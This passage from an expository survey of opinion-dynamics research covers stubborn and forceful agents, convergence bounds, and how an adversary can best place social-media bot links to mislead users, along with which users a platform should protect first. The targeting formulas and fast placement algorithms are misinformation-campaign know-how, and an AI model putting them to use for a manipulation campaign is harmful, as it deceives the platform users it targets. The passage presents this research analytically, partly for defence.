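| All to Carol | All to Carol | 1 | 1 |
| All to Carol | All to Dan | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| All to Dan | All to Carol | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| All to Dan | All to Dan | 0 | 0 |

Every other division gives a mixture of these four outcomes. The senders can therefore bring Ann and Bob to any common belief, but no campaign can make their beliefs differ by more than 1/6.

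Salami and colleagues describe a form of resistance that comes from the receivers' links to one another. In their example with three receivers, the senders can bring about beliefs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75 in one sending group's state, but not 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. In the second case, the three receivers' beliefs would already contribute 0.34 to the second receiver's belief, more than its target of 0.2, and a sender cannot contribute a negative amount. They also show that the senders can give all receivers the same mixed belief only if each receiver hears either every sending group or none. A receiver that hears only one sending group ends up closer to that group's belief than its neighbours do.

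A campaign that could also change the weights receivers give to one another's beliefs would still face limits. Given its neighbours' beliefs, a receiver who hears every sending group can be brought to any target belief, because the campaign can reduce the neighbours' weights as far as necessary. A receiver who hears only some of the groups may be unable to reach the target. In one example, reaching it would require weights of 0.35 and 0.69 on the two neighbours, which add up to more than the receiver's total attention of 1.

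This resistance makes it harder to divide receivers or to control their beliefs precisely. It does not help them learn the truth, because Ann and Bob assign zero belief to their own true state in all four rows of the table.

### Forceful agents who sometimes listen

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, study forceful agents, who, like most celebrities and broadcasters, influence others disproportionately but occasionally listen. Each agent receives one signal at the start, and the truth is defined as the average of these signals. In every round, one random agent meets another. Normally both adopt the average of their opinions. With some probability, a forceful agent instead influences the other without changing its own opinion. The other agent then puts a weight ε of at most one half on its own opinion and the rest on the forceful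 agent's. In some meetings, neither opinion changes.

Because a forceful agent sometimes listens, a backward walk that reaches it will eventually leave again. Suppose Ann and Carol update by simple averaging, and Ann gives Carol a weight of 0.1 while Carol gives Ann a weight of 0.01. At each step, the walk leaves Ann with probability 0.1 and Carol with probability 0.01, so in the long run it spends 10/11 of its time at Carol. The two eventually agree on an opinion that is 10/11 Carol's and 1/11 Ann's. Carol's listening keeps her from determining the final opinion completely, but the error is still large if she rarely listens. If she gave Ann a weight of 0.001, Carol's share would be 99%.

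Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone in their model reaches a consensus with probability one. The gap between the highest and the lowest opinion never widens, and over any long enough stretch of meetings it has a fixed chance of shrinking by a fixed fraction. The consensus itself is random because it depends on the order of the meetings. Its expected value is a weighted average of the first opinions. Without forceful agents, each of the n agents has a weight of 1/n and the group finds the truth exactly. With them, agent i has some other weight πᵢ, and πᵢ − 1/n is its excess influence. The bound is

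√(Σᵢ (πᵢ − 1/n)²) ≤ F / (1 − λ₂)

where F is the probability that a forceful agent influences someone in a given round. The number λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table that describes the average effect of a meeting if nobody were forceful. The difference 1 − λ₂, called the spectral gap, measures how fast opinions mix. A similar bound limits the expected error of the consensus, in proportion to the most extreme first opinion.

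When opinions mix quickly across a network, a forceful agent has less influence because the people it hears from have already heard from everyone else. In a network of separate clusters, the forceful agent mostly hears from people it has already influenced, so its initial opinion spreads widely before anyone moderates it.

The bound can be very loose. In one network of 100 agents, all are equally likely to meet. One of them, Carol, is forceful in half of the meetings that others start with her, and her listeners then give their own opinion half the weight. The bound is 0.495, but the true value is 0.003, because Carol's weight is 1.33% instead of 1%.

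Acemoglu and colleagues conclude from the bound that misinformation vanishes in large, well-connected networks with a fixed number of forceful agents of limited reach. Their argument assumes that the spectral gap stays above a fixed level as the network grows. But only one pair meets per round in their model, so the gap is at most 1/(n − 1), which falls to zero as n grows. The conclusion still holds for the fully mixed group, where Carol's weight shrinks roughly as 4/(3n).

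The effect of a forceful link also depends on its position. In one example, a single link joins two groups of three agents. If the forceful agent is at one end of this link and influences the agent at the other end, each member of the forceful agent's group has a weight of 21%, and each member of the other group has 12.5%. The forceful agent's two fellow members gain as much as it does because opinions within the group blend before they cross the link. If the forceful agent instead influences someone in its own group, it has a weight of 20%, the influenced agent has 14%, and the other four keep exactly one sixth each.

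A general formula in the same paper measures closeness by the average time a random walk takes to reach an agent. Agents closer to the forceful agent than to the person it influences gain weight, and those closer to that person lose weight.

These errors are permanent because the evidence arrives only once. If signals kept arriving and agents used the linear rule, even rare listening would let everyone learn the truth eventually, as in the example of the news channel M.

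### Bottlenecks, distance and speed

With pure averaging and one fully stubborn agent, the layout of the network cannot change the final opinion, but it can delay it for a very long time. In *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Ghaderi and Srikant study this delay in networks where all links run both ways. Each agent takes the plain average of its neighbours' opinions, and a partly stubborn agent adds K copies of its own first opinion to the average. Their convergence time is 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights among agents who can still move. When it is large, it is roughly the number of rounds in which the remaining distance to the final opinions shrinks by a factor of 2.7. For 100 agents, one of them stubborn, the model gives these times:

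| Layout | Fully stubborn agent | Partly stubborn agent (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Star with the stubborn agent at the centre | 1 | 200 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 99 | 10,000 |
| Ring | 2,030 | 2,190 |

If everyone heard everyone and no one was stubborn, opinions would converge almost immediately. A fully stubborn agent slows convergence because it is only one of the 99 agents that each person hears. On the ring, its neighbours give it half their weight, but its opinion has to travel up to 50 steps. With a partly stubborn agent, the fully linked group takes far longer still to converge, because the agent first drifts towards the others and then pulls them back with only 1% of its weight on its first opinion. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) likewise finds that making one agent more stubborn can speed up convergence.

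For fully stubborn agents, Ghaderi and Srikant prove that

convergence time ≤ 2 × L × B × d

Here L is the longest distance from a regular agent to its nearest stubborn agent, and d is the largest number of links of any regular agent. The bottleneck constant, B, is the number of paths that use the busiest link when a shortest path is drawn from every regular agent to a stubborn one. For the ring of 100, L and B are both 50 and d is 2, so the limit is 10,000 rounds, about five times the true value. For the fully linked group, the limit is 198 rounds, twice the true value.

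They also prove a lower limit that applies to any group of regular agents:

convergence time ≥ (total number of links held by the group's members) / (number of links that leave the group)

Suppose a community has 50 members with 20 links each, and only five of these links lead outside. The members' links total 1,000, counting a link between two members once for each of them. The convergence time is then at least 1,000/5 = 200 rounds, however many stubborn agents there are outside.

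These bounds do not determine how quickly opinions converge in more realistic networks. For random networks and for small-world networks, which combine local links with a few long shortcuts, the upper limit on convergence time grows somewhat faster than the number of agents. The general lower limit for fully stubborn agents can stay constant as the network grows, and Ghaderi and Srikant do not close the gap between the two limits.

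A tightly linked community can also keep its members close to the opinion of its own stubborn agent. Ghaderi and Srikant show that final opinions behave like voltages in an electrical circuit, where links are wires of equal resistance and each fully stubborn agent holds a fixed voltage. Suppose two communities of ten, each fully linked inside, have one link between them. One contains a stubborn agent with opinion 0 and the other a stubborn agent with opinion 1, neither at an end of the connecting link. Most of the voltage drop occurs across that link, so the agents at its ends settle at 0.14 and 0.86, and the other regular members settle at 0.07 and 0.93. If only the first community had a stubborn agent, the second would eventually adopt its opinion too, but the convergence time would be at least 91 rounds, compared with 9 for a fully linked group of ten on its own.

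Communities can do more than delay the spread of stubborn beliefs if their members keep collecting evidence and use the log-linear rule. Each round that the backward walk spends among regular agents then adds one signal's worth of evidence. In the community of 50, the walk takes at least 200 rounds to leave, averaged over members in proportion to their links. If everyone tosses the coin, the evidence adds up to at least 200 × 0.081 = 16, enough to offset a fixed report that gives the true state one chance in ten million. The evidence only delays the loss of the truth if the stubborn claim grows every round, as a bot's does.

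## Where in a network stubborn agents do the most damage

People who deploy bots can usually choose which users to target. In the second half of their paper, Vial and Subramanian ask how an adversary with a fixed number of bot links should place them to mislead the typical agent as much as possible. A platform can also use the solution to decide which users to protect first.

### The adversary's problem

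The adversary wants the typical estimate at the time horizon to be as low as possible. That estimate depends on who hears whom, and platforms such as Twitter do not publish the whole network. Vial and Subramanian instead minimise p, the probability that a backward walk's move to a neighbour lands on a regular agent. This probability depends only on the size of each user's audience and the number of sources the user follows, both of which are public on Twitter.

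Let aᵢ be the number of regular agents who hear agent i, kᵢ the number of regular agents whom i hears, and bᵢ the number of bots that the adversary attaches to i. If m is the sum of all the audiences, the chance of meeting a bot is

1 − p = Σᵢ (aᵢ/m) × bᵢ/(kᵢ + bᵢ)

The first factor is the chance that the walk arrives at agent i, and the second is the chance that its next move leads to a bot. The adversary chooses whole numbers bᵢ that add up to at most a budget b.

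Suppose 100 agents hear Ann and 100 hear Bob, but Ann hears only four agents while Bob hears 100. For simplicity, suppose also that the walk always arrives at one of these two, with equal probability. Four bot links on Ann take half of the attention she gives to others, so the chance of meeting a bot is 25% per move. The same four links on Bob take 4/104 of his, so the chance is about 2%. With θ = 0.6 and η = 0.9, the formula from Theorem 1 gives a typical estimate after ten rounds of 0.24 when the bots target Ann and 0.55 when they target Bob. In a larger network both chances shrink by the same factor, so the chance of meeting a bot is still 13 times as high when the bots target Ann.

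### How to divide the links

The problem is easier if the adversary can use fractions of a link. One more unit of bots on agent i then raises the chance of meeting a bot at the rate

aᵢkᵢ / (m(kᵢ + bᵢ)²)

which falls as bots accumulate. In the best division, this rate is the same for every agent who has bots, because otherwise the adversary would gain by moving some of them. No agent without bots can offer a higher rate. If we write the common rate as h²/m, every targeted agent satisfies

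kᵢ + bᵢ = √(aᵢkᵢ)/h

Adding this up over the targeted agents, whose bots must use up the budget, gives

h = Σ√(aᵢkᵢ) / (b + Σkᵢ)

The square root covers the product of audience and sources because the rate contains that product. With rᵢ = aᵢ/kᵢ, the ratio of audience to sources, the solution becomes

bᵢ = kᵢ(√rᵢ/h − 1) if √rᵢ is greater than h, and 0 otherwise.

To find the targets, the adversary ranks the agents by this ratio, computes h for the first agent, the first two, and so on, and takes the largest value. With a budget of four, h is 20/8 = 2.5 for Ann alone and 120/108 = 1.11 for Ann and Bob together. The correct value is therefore 2.5, and Bob gets nothing because his √r is only 1. The table shows the results for larger budgets.

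| Budget | Links on Ann | Links on Bob | Bots among Ann's sources | Bots among Bob's sources | Chance of meeting a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| 112 | 32 | 80 | 89% | 44% | 67% |

Bob becomes worth targeting only when bots already make up 80% of Ann's sources.

Vial and Subramanian interpret the ratio as a balance between influence and susceptibility. An agent with many listeners is influential, and one with few sources is susceptible because each bot takes a larger share of its attention. The best attack links no bots to users below the threshold. Above it, users with the same ratio get the same share of bots among their sources, however many listeners and sources they have. A user with a million listeners and 40,000 sources would get the same share as Ann, though this would take 10,000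 times as many links.

When all links in a network run both ways, every user has as many listeners as sources. Every ratio in the formula is then 1, so the best fractional plan gives all users the same share of bots, and no placement can raise the chance of meeting a bot above b/(m + b). The adversary gains from careful placement only when some users have many more listeners than sources.

### Finding the placement in a large network

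Real links come in whole numbers. The paper's exact method starts from any division of the budget of b links. In each pass, it tries moving one link from each agent to each other agent and makes the move that improves the objective most. It stops when no move improves it. The objective has a discrete form of convexity, which guarantees that the final division is the best overall. One pass over all pairs of n agents takes about n² steps, and the method may need up to about b passes.

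Vial and Subramanian consider this infeasible for a network the size of Twitter, so they propose a randomised method. The method computes the fractional plan and then assigns each bot link to an agent drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to the plan. Its running time is of order n log n + b.

Their guarantee, Theorem 3 in the full version and Theorem 2 in the journal, is that with high probability the random placement achieves at least 1/(2 + δ) of the best possible chance of meeting a bot, for any δ above zero. The factor of 2 is a worst case. When a bot is linked to agent i, on average at most bᵢ other bots are linked to the same agent, so the agent listens to at most kᵢ + bᵢ + 1 sources on average instead of the planned kᵢ + bᵢ. Since every agent hears at least one other, this is at most twice the planned number. If every target hears at least ten agents, the expected loss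 is at most about 9%.

The probability of falling short of the guarantee is at most

exp(−c × m(1 − p)/r), with c = δ²/(4(2 + δ)²)

where 1 − p is the value for the fractional plan and r is the largest ratio in the network. Suppose there are 30 million links, the plan achieves 1%, and the largest ratio is 1,000. The probability that the random placement achieves less than a third of the optimum is then below one in 4,000. For Ann and Bob with four links, the bound never drops below 0.6 and is useless, because a single user dominates the problem.

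The exact solution takes less computation than the paper suggests. Each agent's contribution to the sum depends only on its own bots, and each extra bot adds less than the one before, so it is optimal to add links one at a time, always where the next one adds most. In the example, the first link on Ann adds 20 units, the next three add 13, 10 and 7, and the first link on Bob adds 1. With a priority queue, this takes about n + b log n steps for n agents and b links. For 4.8 million agents and 172,000 links, that is roughly ten million steps, while one pass of the exchange method takes more than 20 trillion. The computation required therefore does little to protect a large platform from this kind of attack.

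### Tests on four real networks

Vial and Subramanian simulated the two-count rule on four networks:

| Network | What it links | Agents | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnutella | Computers that share files | 6,301 | 20,777 |
| Wiki-Vote | Wikipedia users in votes on administrators | 7,115 | 103,689 |
| Pokec | Members of a Slovakian social network | 1,632,803 | 30,622,564 |
| LiveJournal | Members of a blogging platform | 4,847,571 | 68,993,773 |

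The simulations used θ = 0.5 and η = 0.9 and ran for 101 rounds, five times per network and placement method. There were 0.25% as many bot links as existing links, or 52 in Gnutella. If the bots had taken the same small share of everyone's attention, the formula would give a typical final estimate of 0.45. To lower it to 0.25 with the same number of links, the adversary would have to place them so that the chance of meeting a bot was seven times as high.

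The comparison included four simple ways of drawing targets at random: with equal probability, in proportion to audience, in proportion to the number of sources, and in proportion to the ratio of the two. It also included PageRank, a standard measure of influence that uses the entire network. An agent's PageRank is how often a backward walk visits it when the walk restarts at a random agent with probability ε at each step.

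The exact or randomised method produced the lowest average estimate in most rounds on all four networks. Vial and Subramanian ran the exact method only on the two small networks, where it noticeably beat the randomised one. The ratio-based method was the best of the four simple ones, but it draws Ann and the user with a million listeners equally often, although the second needs far more links, and it wastes some links on users below the threshold. PageRank did better with smaller ε, which makes the walks longer, but it never matched the proposed methods.

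PageRank measures only an agent's influence, but the effect of a bot link also depends on how many sources the agent has, because the link captures only a share of the walks that pass through the agent. Vial and Subramanian find it surprising that PageRank lost, since it uses much more information. The tests did not include a rule that combines PageRank with the number of sources, so they do not show that knowing the whole network is useless to an adversary.

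In tests with budgets between 0.0625% and 1% of links, the advantage over the simple methods generally grew as the budget shrank. The Ann and Bob example shows why. With four links, the best placement gives a 25% chance of meeting a bot, compared with 4% if the bots take equal shares of both users' attention. With 112 links, the chances are 67% and 52%.

### How good a proxy p is

Minimising p is equivalent to minimising the typical estimate only in the limit of a large random network, and even there Vial and Subramanian do not prove a technical condition on the placement. For other networks, they call p a "nonrigorous" stand-in. They report that p and the final estimates were "closely correlated" in simulations on all four networks, but they show this in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient.

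In some networks, p is misleading. Suppose Ann and Carol each have 100 listeners and four sources, but nobody listens to Ann's listeners, while each of Carol's listeners has a large audience. By the formula for p, the two are equally good targets. But backward walks pass through Carol far more often, so a bot that reaches her misleads many more people. In a random network this difference averages out, because influential people are no more likely to listen to Carol than to Ann. That may not be true of real networks.

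The simulations are evidence that the proxy p predicts the model's outcome on four real networks. They do not show how real users would respond to the same bots, because the simulated agents follow the model exactly and two of the networks do not consist of people who read one another's posts.

### Placement when nobody receives signals

Most other work on placement uses averaging models without signals. In these models, a single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone it can reach to its opinion, as a bot does under the two-count rule in a fixed network. Its position therefore matters only when there is a deadline, as in Vial and Subramanian's model, or rival stubborn agents. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) studies the case with rivals, where some stubborn agents already hold opinion 0 and the task is to find the best place for one new stubborn agent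 with opinion 1.

Hunter and Zaman (2018), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics*, study a stubborn agent who joins a social network and can win a limited number of followers. Take the earlier example in which Ann hears Bob and a stubborn Carol at 0.1, while Bob hears Ann and a stubborn Dan at 0.9. Now a newcomer with opinion 1 gains followers who give it as much attention as each of their other sources:

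| Who follows the newcomer | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Ann | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Bob | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Ann and Bob have equally many sources and listeners, but Ann is the better target because her initial opinion is further from the newcomer's. A rule based only on sources and listeners would not account for this difference.

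The table also shows diminishing returns. Bob adds 0.11 to the average on his own, but only 0.06 if Ann already follows. Hunter and Zaman prove that this property, called submodularity, holds in general. It guarantees that an adversary who picks followers one at a time, always taking the one who helps most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain in the average opinion. The guarantee does not cover another goal they consider, pushing as many people as possible past a threshold, such as the point at which they would vote for a candidate.

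In this model, people may also become harder to persuade over time. As long as their attention to new posts does not fade too fast, this does not change where opinions settle on average, so the best long-run targets stay the same.

The method's main disadvantage is that it needs the whole network and a lot of computing time. With hundreds of thousands of users, finding the final opinions for a single candidate can take over a second, so one round of picking can take days. To save time, Hunter and Zaman test only candidates with a high harmonic influence centrality, which measures how much the average opinion would change if that person became stubborn and switched their opinion from 0 to 1. On Twitter networks of tens of thousands of people who discussed Brexit or the French Gilets Jaunes protests, the method outperformed several common ways of choosing targets.

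According to Vial and Subramanian, earlier placement methods by Yildiz and colleagues and by Sadler also require knowing the whole network and inverting a matrix, which takes about n³ steps. Both use the voter model, in which an agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour.

Recent algorithms for partly stubborn agents are much faster. In *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) choose k agents and set their initial opinions to 0 to lower a weighted average of everyone's final opinions. Each initial opinion contributes separately to this average, so choosing one target does not affect the value of another. Their method estimates these contributions from random walks that start at a sample of agents. It picked 50 targets among 41.7 million Twitter users in 34 seconds.

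In their model, links run both ways and each agent gives its first opinion the same weight as each neighbour's current one. If everyone also counts equally in the average, each first opinion has a weight of 1/n in that average. A hub influences many people, but those people dilute its opinion to the same extent. The best targets are then the k agents with the highest first opinions, wherever they are in the network. As in Vial and Subramanian's formula, two-way links remove the advantage of a central position.

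An adversary may also be able to change how stubborn people are. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all initial opinions are known exactly, the adversary raises the average most by making the person with the highest opinion fully stubborn and everyone else fully open. Everyone then adopts that opinion, so the plan fails completely if that person's opinion turns out to be wrong. Suppose the initial opinions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and any one of them may really be zero. The best worst-case plan divides influence among the top four people, giving slightly more to those with lower opinions so that each contributes equally to the average. This guarantees an average of 0.55, whereas relying on the top person alone could produce an average of zero.

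### Which users to protect

Vial and Subramanian's result suggests that a platform should first protect users with a large audience and few sources. If it keeps all bots away from Ann, the adversary needs 100 links on Bob to do as much damage as four links on Ann would have done. Ann can also protect herself by listening to more regular agents. If she adds 20 to her four sources, four bots get 14% of her attention instead of 50%. This helps only if the new sources are not listening to bots.

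The order in which to protect users changes if the adversary can take over accounts. A bot link gives the adversary only a share of a user's attention, but a hijacked account gives it the user's whole audience, however many sources the user has. Bob is then as valuable a target as Ann. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* similarly suggests that the members with the most links are good ones to replace with stubborn agents if the aim is to spread an opinion quickly. Protection against hijacking should go first to users with the largest audiences, while protection against bots should weigh each user's audience against their number of sources.

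A bot also has to persuade its target to listen. Vial and Subramanian assign the same cost to every link, but a user with many listeners and few sources may be particularly selective. In the example, Ann remains the better target for an adversary who would place four links on her until each costs 25 times as much as a link to Bob.

Unlike an outside adversary, the platform knows the whole network. It can therefore rank users by how many times backward walks visit them instead of by audience size, which lets it distinguish Ann's listeners from Carol's. But any such ranking measures how much a user would mislead others. A person with two sources and no listeners is highly vulnerable to a single bot, yet the adversary in this model would not target that person, and a platform that followed the ranking would protect them last.

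## Stubborn agents who are right, and stubborn agents who contradict each other

Almost every stubborn agent discussed so far has promoted a falsehood. But in these models, a doctor who ignores rumours about a vaccine is also stubborn, and so are rival campaigners who never move toward each other's views.

### When the stubborn agent is right

Suppose Carol is certain of the true state and Ann uses the linear rule. Averaging with Carol multiplies Ann's doubt, meaning her belief in the false state, by 1 − w. A toss does not raise this doubt on average, so its expected value falls by at least a fraction w every round, whatever its starting value. Once the doubt is small, its logarithm falls by 0.081 − ln(1 − w) per round on average. With w = 0.1, the doubt falls tenfold about every 12 rounds, compared with 28 if Ann were alone.

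Horstman and colleagues obtain the same result for networks from their instability condition. If all partisans are certain of the truth, regular agents could fail to settle on it only if

D < ln ρ(W)

The relative entropy D is never negative, and ln ρ(W) is negative if every regular agent can hear a partisan, directly or through other agents. The inequality therefore never holds, for any network, weights or number of partisans. In a simulated network of 100 agents with one truthful partisan, the regular agents agreed with one another after about ten tosses and settled on the truth soon afterwards.

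The argument about Ann's doubt does not use her evidence, so it would hold even if her coin behaved the same in both states. This is the weakness of relying on Carol. If Ann gives Carol more than 7.8% of the weight, she ends up with Carol's opinion whether it is true or false. With less weight, Ann learns the truth if Carol is right and wavers forever if Carol is wrong. Since Ann could learn from her own coin, a truthful Carol only speeds up her learning, while a mistaken Carol prevents it. Bob has more to gain because he has no coin and cannot learn without others.

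A stubborn agent who is right but not certain can keep Ann from becoming certain. Suppose Carol always gives the true state a probability of 0.9 and Ann uses the log-linear rule with w = 0.1. Ann's average log-odds settle at 2.20 + 0.81 = 3.01, a belief of 95%, where 2.20 comes from Carol and 0.81 from Ann's own tosses. Without Carol, Ann would become certain, because her old tosses would keep their full weight.

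The listeners must also trust the agent who is right. Bu and Melatos (2023), in *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies and opponents*, simulate agents who estimate the bias of a coin. Agents can be opponents, who move their beliefs away from each other's. In groups of 100 mutual opponents without a partisan, 14% of the agents settled on the true bias. When one member was a partisan who held the true bias, 11% of the others did.

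### When somebody sends misleading news

A truthful stubborn agent is more useful when the evidence is corrupt. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius study a sender, such as a firm or a government, who wants people to believe a falsehood. The sender pays a fixed cost for each person targeted and then keeps sending that person misleading signals that look like ordinary news. If ordinary news is right six times in ten, slightly more than one misleading item for every five ordinary ones makes a targeted person's news favour the falsehood.

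As under the min rule, each regular agent keeps a separate private record of its own news. Its belief is a weighted average of this record and its neighbours' beliefs. Some stubborn agents know the truth and never change their beliefs. In the long run, a targeted agent's record assigns probability one to the falsehood. The other regular agents' records assign probability one to the truth or, if their news is uninformative, have no effect. An agent's belief in the falsehood is then the probability that a backward walk starting at that agent stops at a targeted agent's record.

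The formula is simple if every regular agent gives weight u to its own record and r to knowledgeable stubborn agents, and the sender targets everybody:

belief in the falsehood = u/(u + r)

At a deadline, each agent chooses between two actions, such as getting vaccinated or not. The agent takes the wrong one if its belief in the falsehood exceeds (1 − b)/2, where b measures how attractive the wrong action is for other reasons. With b = 0 the threshold is 50%, and with b = 0.6 it is 20%. The sender gains 1 for each agent who takes the wrong action only because of the misleading news.

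Suppose Ann hears Bob, Bob hears Ann and Eve, and Eve hears Bob and Carol, who knows the truth. Each regular agent gives weight u to its own record and divides the rest equally among its neighbours. The threshold is 20%, and targeting a person costs 1.2.

- With u = 2%, the sender can't succeed. Even if it targets all three, Ann's belief in the falsehood is only 16%, and the others' are lower, because nearly every walk reaches Carol before it stops at a record.
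- With u = 1/3, the sender targets only Bob. Bob's belief in the falsehood is 50%, Ann's is 33% and Eve's is 17%. Two people take the wrong action, which leaves a profit of 0.8.
- With u = 90%, targeting Bob misleads only Bob, because Ann's belief is 9%. Each success costs more than it is worth, so the sender gives up.

Mostagir and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. If people put very little weight on their own news, one knowledgeable agent protects the whole society at any cost of targeting. If b is above 0.5, there are costs at which a society with moderate weights can be manipulated but a very individualistic one cannot. The individualistic society loses this protection if targeting a person costs less than 1, because the sender can then profitably mislead its members one by one.

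A person who ignores the news can still be misled if others follow it, because the falsehood can arrive through friends. Mostagir and colleagues also let people discount their news when they suspect manipulation, and find that this is equivalent to lowering u. The group is protected if everyone is sceptical enough, but a small increase in scepticism can do harm by moving an individualistic society into the vulnerable middle range.

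The sender may also mislead fewer people when people are easier to mislead. In one example with the same line of agents, Ann divides her weight equally between her record and Bob, while Bob and Eve each give one third to their record and to each neighbour. At a threshold of 35%, the sender has to target both Ann and Eve, and all three take the wrong action. At 20%, targeting Ann alone misleads her and Bob. The sender prefers this because misleading a third person is not worth the cost of a second target.

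### Where the knowledgeable agents should be

In a group of n people who all hear one another and weigh everyone equally, u is 1/n. If m of them know the truth, r is m/n, so the others' belief in the falsehood is at most 1/(m + 1). One knowledgeable agent is enough when b = 0, and four are enough when b = 0.6, even in a group of a million. Mostagir and colleagues extend this to other dense networks, where a fixed number of knowledgeable agents is enough wherever they are in the network.

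Their definition of a dense network, however, requires people to pay little attention to their own news, and the protection comes from a low u as much as from the number of links. If everybody in a group of 100 still hears everybody else but gives one third of the weight to their own record, four knowledgeable agents leave the others with a 93% belief in the falsehood.

In sparse networks, the influence of people who know the truth depends on where they are. Suppose 100 people form a ring in which each hears only the person before them and gives about 1% of the weight to their own record. Four of them know the truth, and the sender targets all the others. If the four sit next to one another, they help no more than one would, because three of them are heard only by another of the four. Belief in the falsehood then grows along the ring to 62%, and with b = 0 the last 27 people take the wrong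 action. If the four are evenly spaced, no one's belief in the falsehood exceeds 21%.

Even spacing is no longer enough when people on the ring give half the weight to their own record. The person right after a knowledgeable agent then has a belief of 50%, and the next one 75%. With b = 0 and messages that cost the sender little, half the population would have to know the truth. More generally, in symmetric networks where people weigh their own record and each neighbour equally, it is enough for each regular agent to hear (1 + b)/(1 − b) knowledgeable agents. The sender can succeed even when many people know the truth, if too few links connect them to the others. In another of the paper's examples, half the population knows the truth, but the sender succeeds because only one link connects that half to the other.

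All these results assume that the stubborn agents are right. If a stubborn agent is wrong, the same low u that protects people from misleading news would make them believe that agent over accurate news.

### Opposing camps without evidence

When stubborn agents disagree, regular agents who only average opinions end up at different mixtures of the stubborn agents' opinions, as Ann and Bob did between Carol at 0.1 and Dan at 0.9. These mixtures are stable if people hear everyone in every round. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* shows that opinions keep fluctuating if people instead meet one at a time, at random.

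Suppose that at each meeting Ann hears either Carol, whose opinion is 0, or Dan, whose opinion is 1, with equal probability, and moves halfway towards the opinion she hears. If her opinion is written in binary, each meeting shifts the digits after the point one place to the right and puts a new digit in front, 0 for Carol or 1 for Dan. The newest digit always has weight 1/2, so Ann's opinion never settles. Ten meetings in a row with Dan bring it above 0.999, ten in a row with Carol bring it below 0.001, and both runs happen sooner or later. In the long run, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

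If Ann moves a share x of the way toward the other person's opinion at each meeting, her average opinion is still one half, but the variance is x/(4(2 − x)). The standard deviation is 0.29 for x = 0.5 and 0.11 for x = 0.1. Her opinion therefore fluctuates less when x is smaller, but it doesn't stop fluctuating.

The general theorem covers any regular agent whom two stubborn agents with different opinions can influence, directly or through a chain. If Ann is such an agent and her opinion stays constant, everyone she meets must share it, or a meeting would move her. Everyone they meet must share it too, and eventually so must all the stubborn agents who influence her. Those agents disagree, so Ann's opinion can't stay constant. A similar argument shows that it never converges to anyone else's.

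In some large networks, most regular agents have almost the same average opinion and the same variance. This happens when few links lead to stubborn agents and the position of a backward random walk becomes almost independent of its starting point long before the walk reaches a stubborn agent. The regular agents may still disagree at any given moment, because their opinions may swing at different times.

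### Duelling partisans and a coin

Evidence does not resolve the dispute either. Horstman and colleagues show that, under the linear rule, regular agents' beliefs can converge only if all the partisans who influence them agree. Even an agent who is certain of one camp's view becomes less certain as soon as it hears from anyone who does not share that certainty.

Bu and Melatos simulated a dispute between two camps of partisans in a fully linked network of 100 agents who all see the same coin tosses. The coin's true bias is 0.6, but one camp is certain it is 0.3 and the other is certain it is 0.9. Regular agents move a quarter of the way towards their neighbours' average belief after each toss. With one partisan on each side, the regular agents divide their belief among these three values and mostly favour the truth. In one stretch of 500 tosses, their belief in the true bias fell below 0.8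 eight times and below 0.6 twice, once in favour of each camp. They changed their minds more often than when the two partisans agreed.

Bu and Melatos then made 40 of the 100 agents partisans and counted the periods in which the regular agents' beliefs stayed nearly constant:

| Partisans for 0.3 | Partisans for 0.9 | Steady periods near 0.3 | Steady periods near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1,774 | 1,690 |
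| 30 | 10 | 2,796 | 1,162 |
| 39 | 1 | 2,547 | 170 |

Each camp's share of the periods is roughly proportional to its size. The periods are short, averaging 2.1 rounds when the camps are equal and 3.4 when they are most unequal. With a single dissenter among the 40 partisans, they last about a third as long as they would if all 40 agreed.

When all 40 partisans believe 0.3, the regular agents keep some belief in the truth. By the condition of Horstman and colleagues, the partisans' weight lowers the logarithm of a small belief in the truth by 0.106 per round, while the coin raises it by 0.192. When the partisans are split equally between 0.3 and 0.9, the regular agents lose all belief in the truth. An agent who divides its belief equally between 0.3 and 0.9 expects heads with probability 0.6, just as the truth predicts, so the coin gives it no reason to return to the truth. The coin still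 helps a little because beliefs keep swinging between the camps, but by a rough calculation the gain is 0.08 per round, less than the loss of 0.106. Two camps on opposite sides of the truth can therefore eliminate belief in it even when neither could do so with all the partisans on its side.

### Two bots on a synthetic Twitter

In the two-count model of Azzimonti and Fernandes, one bot adds only tails to its counts and the other only heads. Each adds 25 per round, 50 times what a bot in Vial and Subramanian's model would add with the same weight on neighbours.

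Azzimonti and Fernandes generated a network of 3,991 agents and 87,134 links that resembles Twitter in features such as the average number of followers, about 22. Some 600 agents (15%) follow one of the two bots, matching the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were only a little confident that they could recognise fake news. The other agents ignore bots but cannot tell when a friend's opinion comes from one. Agents give half their weight to neighbours, and each link is active in any round with probability one half. The true value is 0.5, midway between the two bots' opinions. Azzimonti and Fernandes ran 1,000 rounds on 1,233 versions of the network, which differed in who followed a bot and in how the followers were divided between the two.

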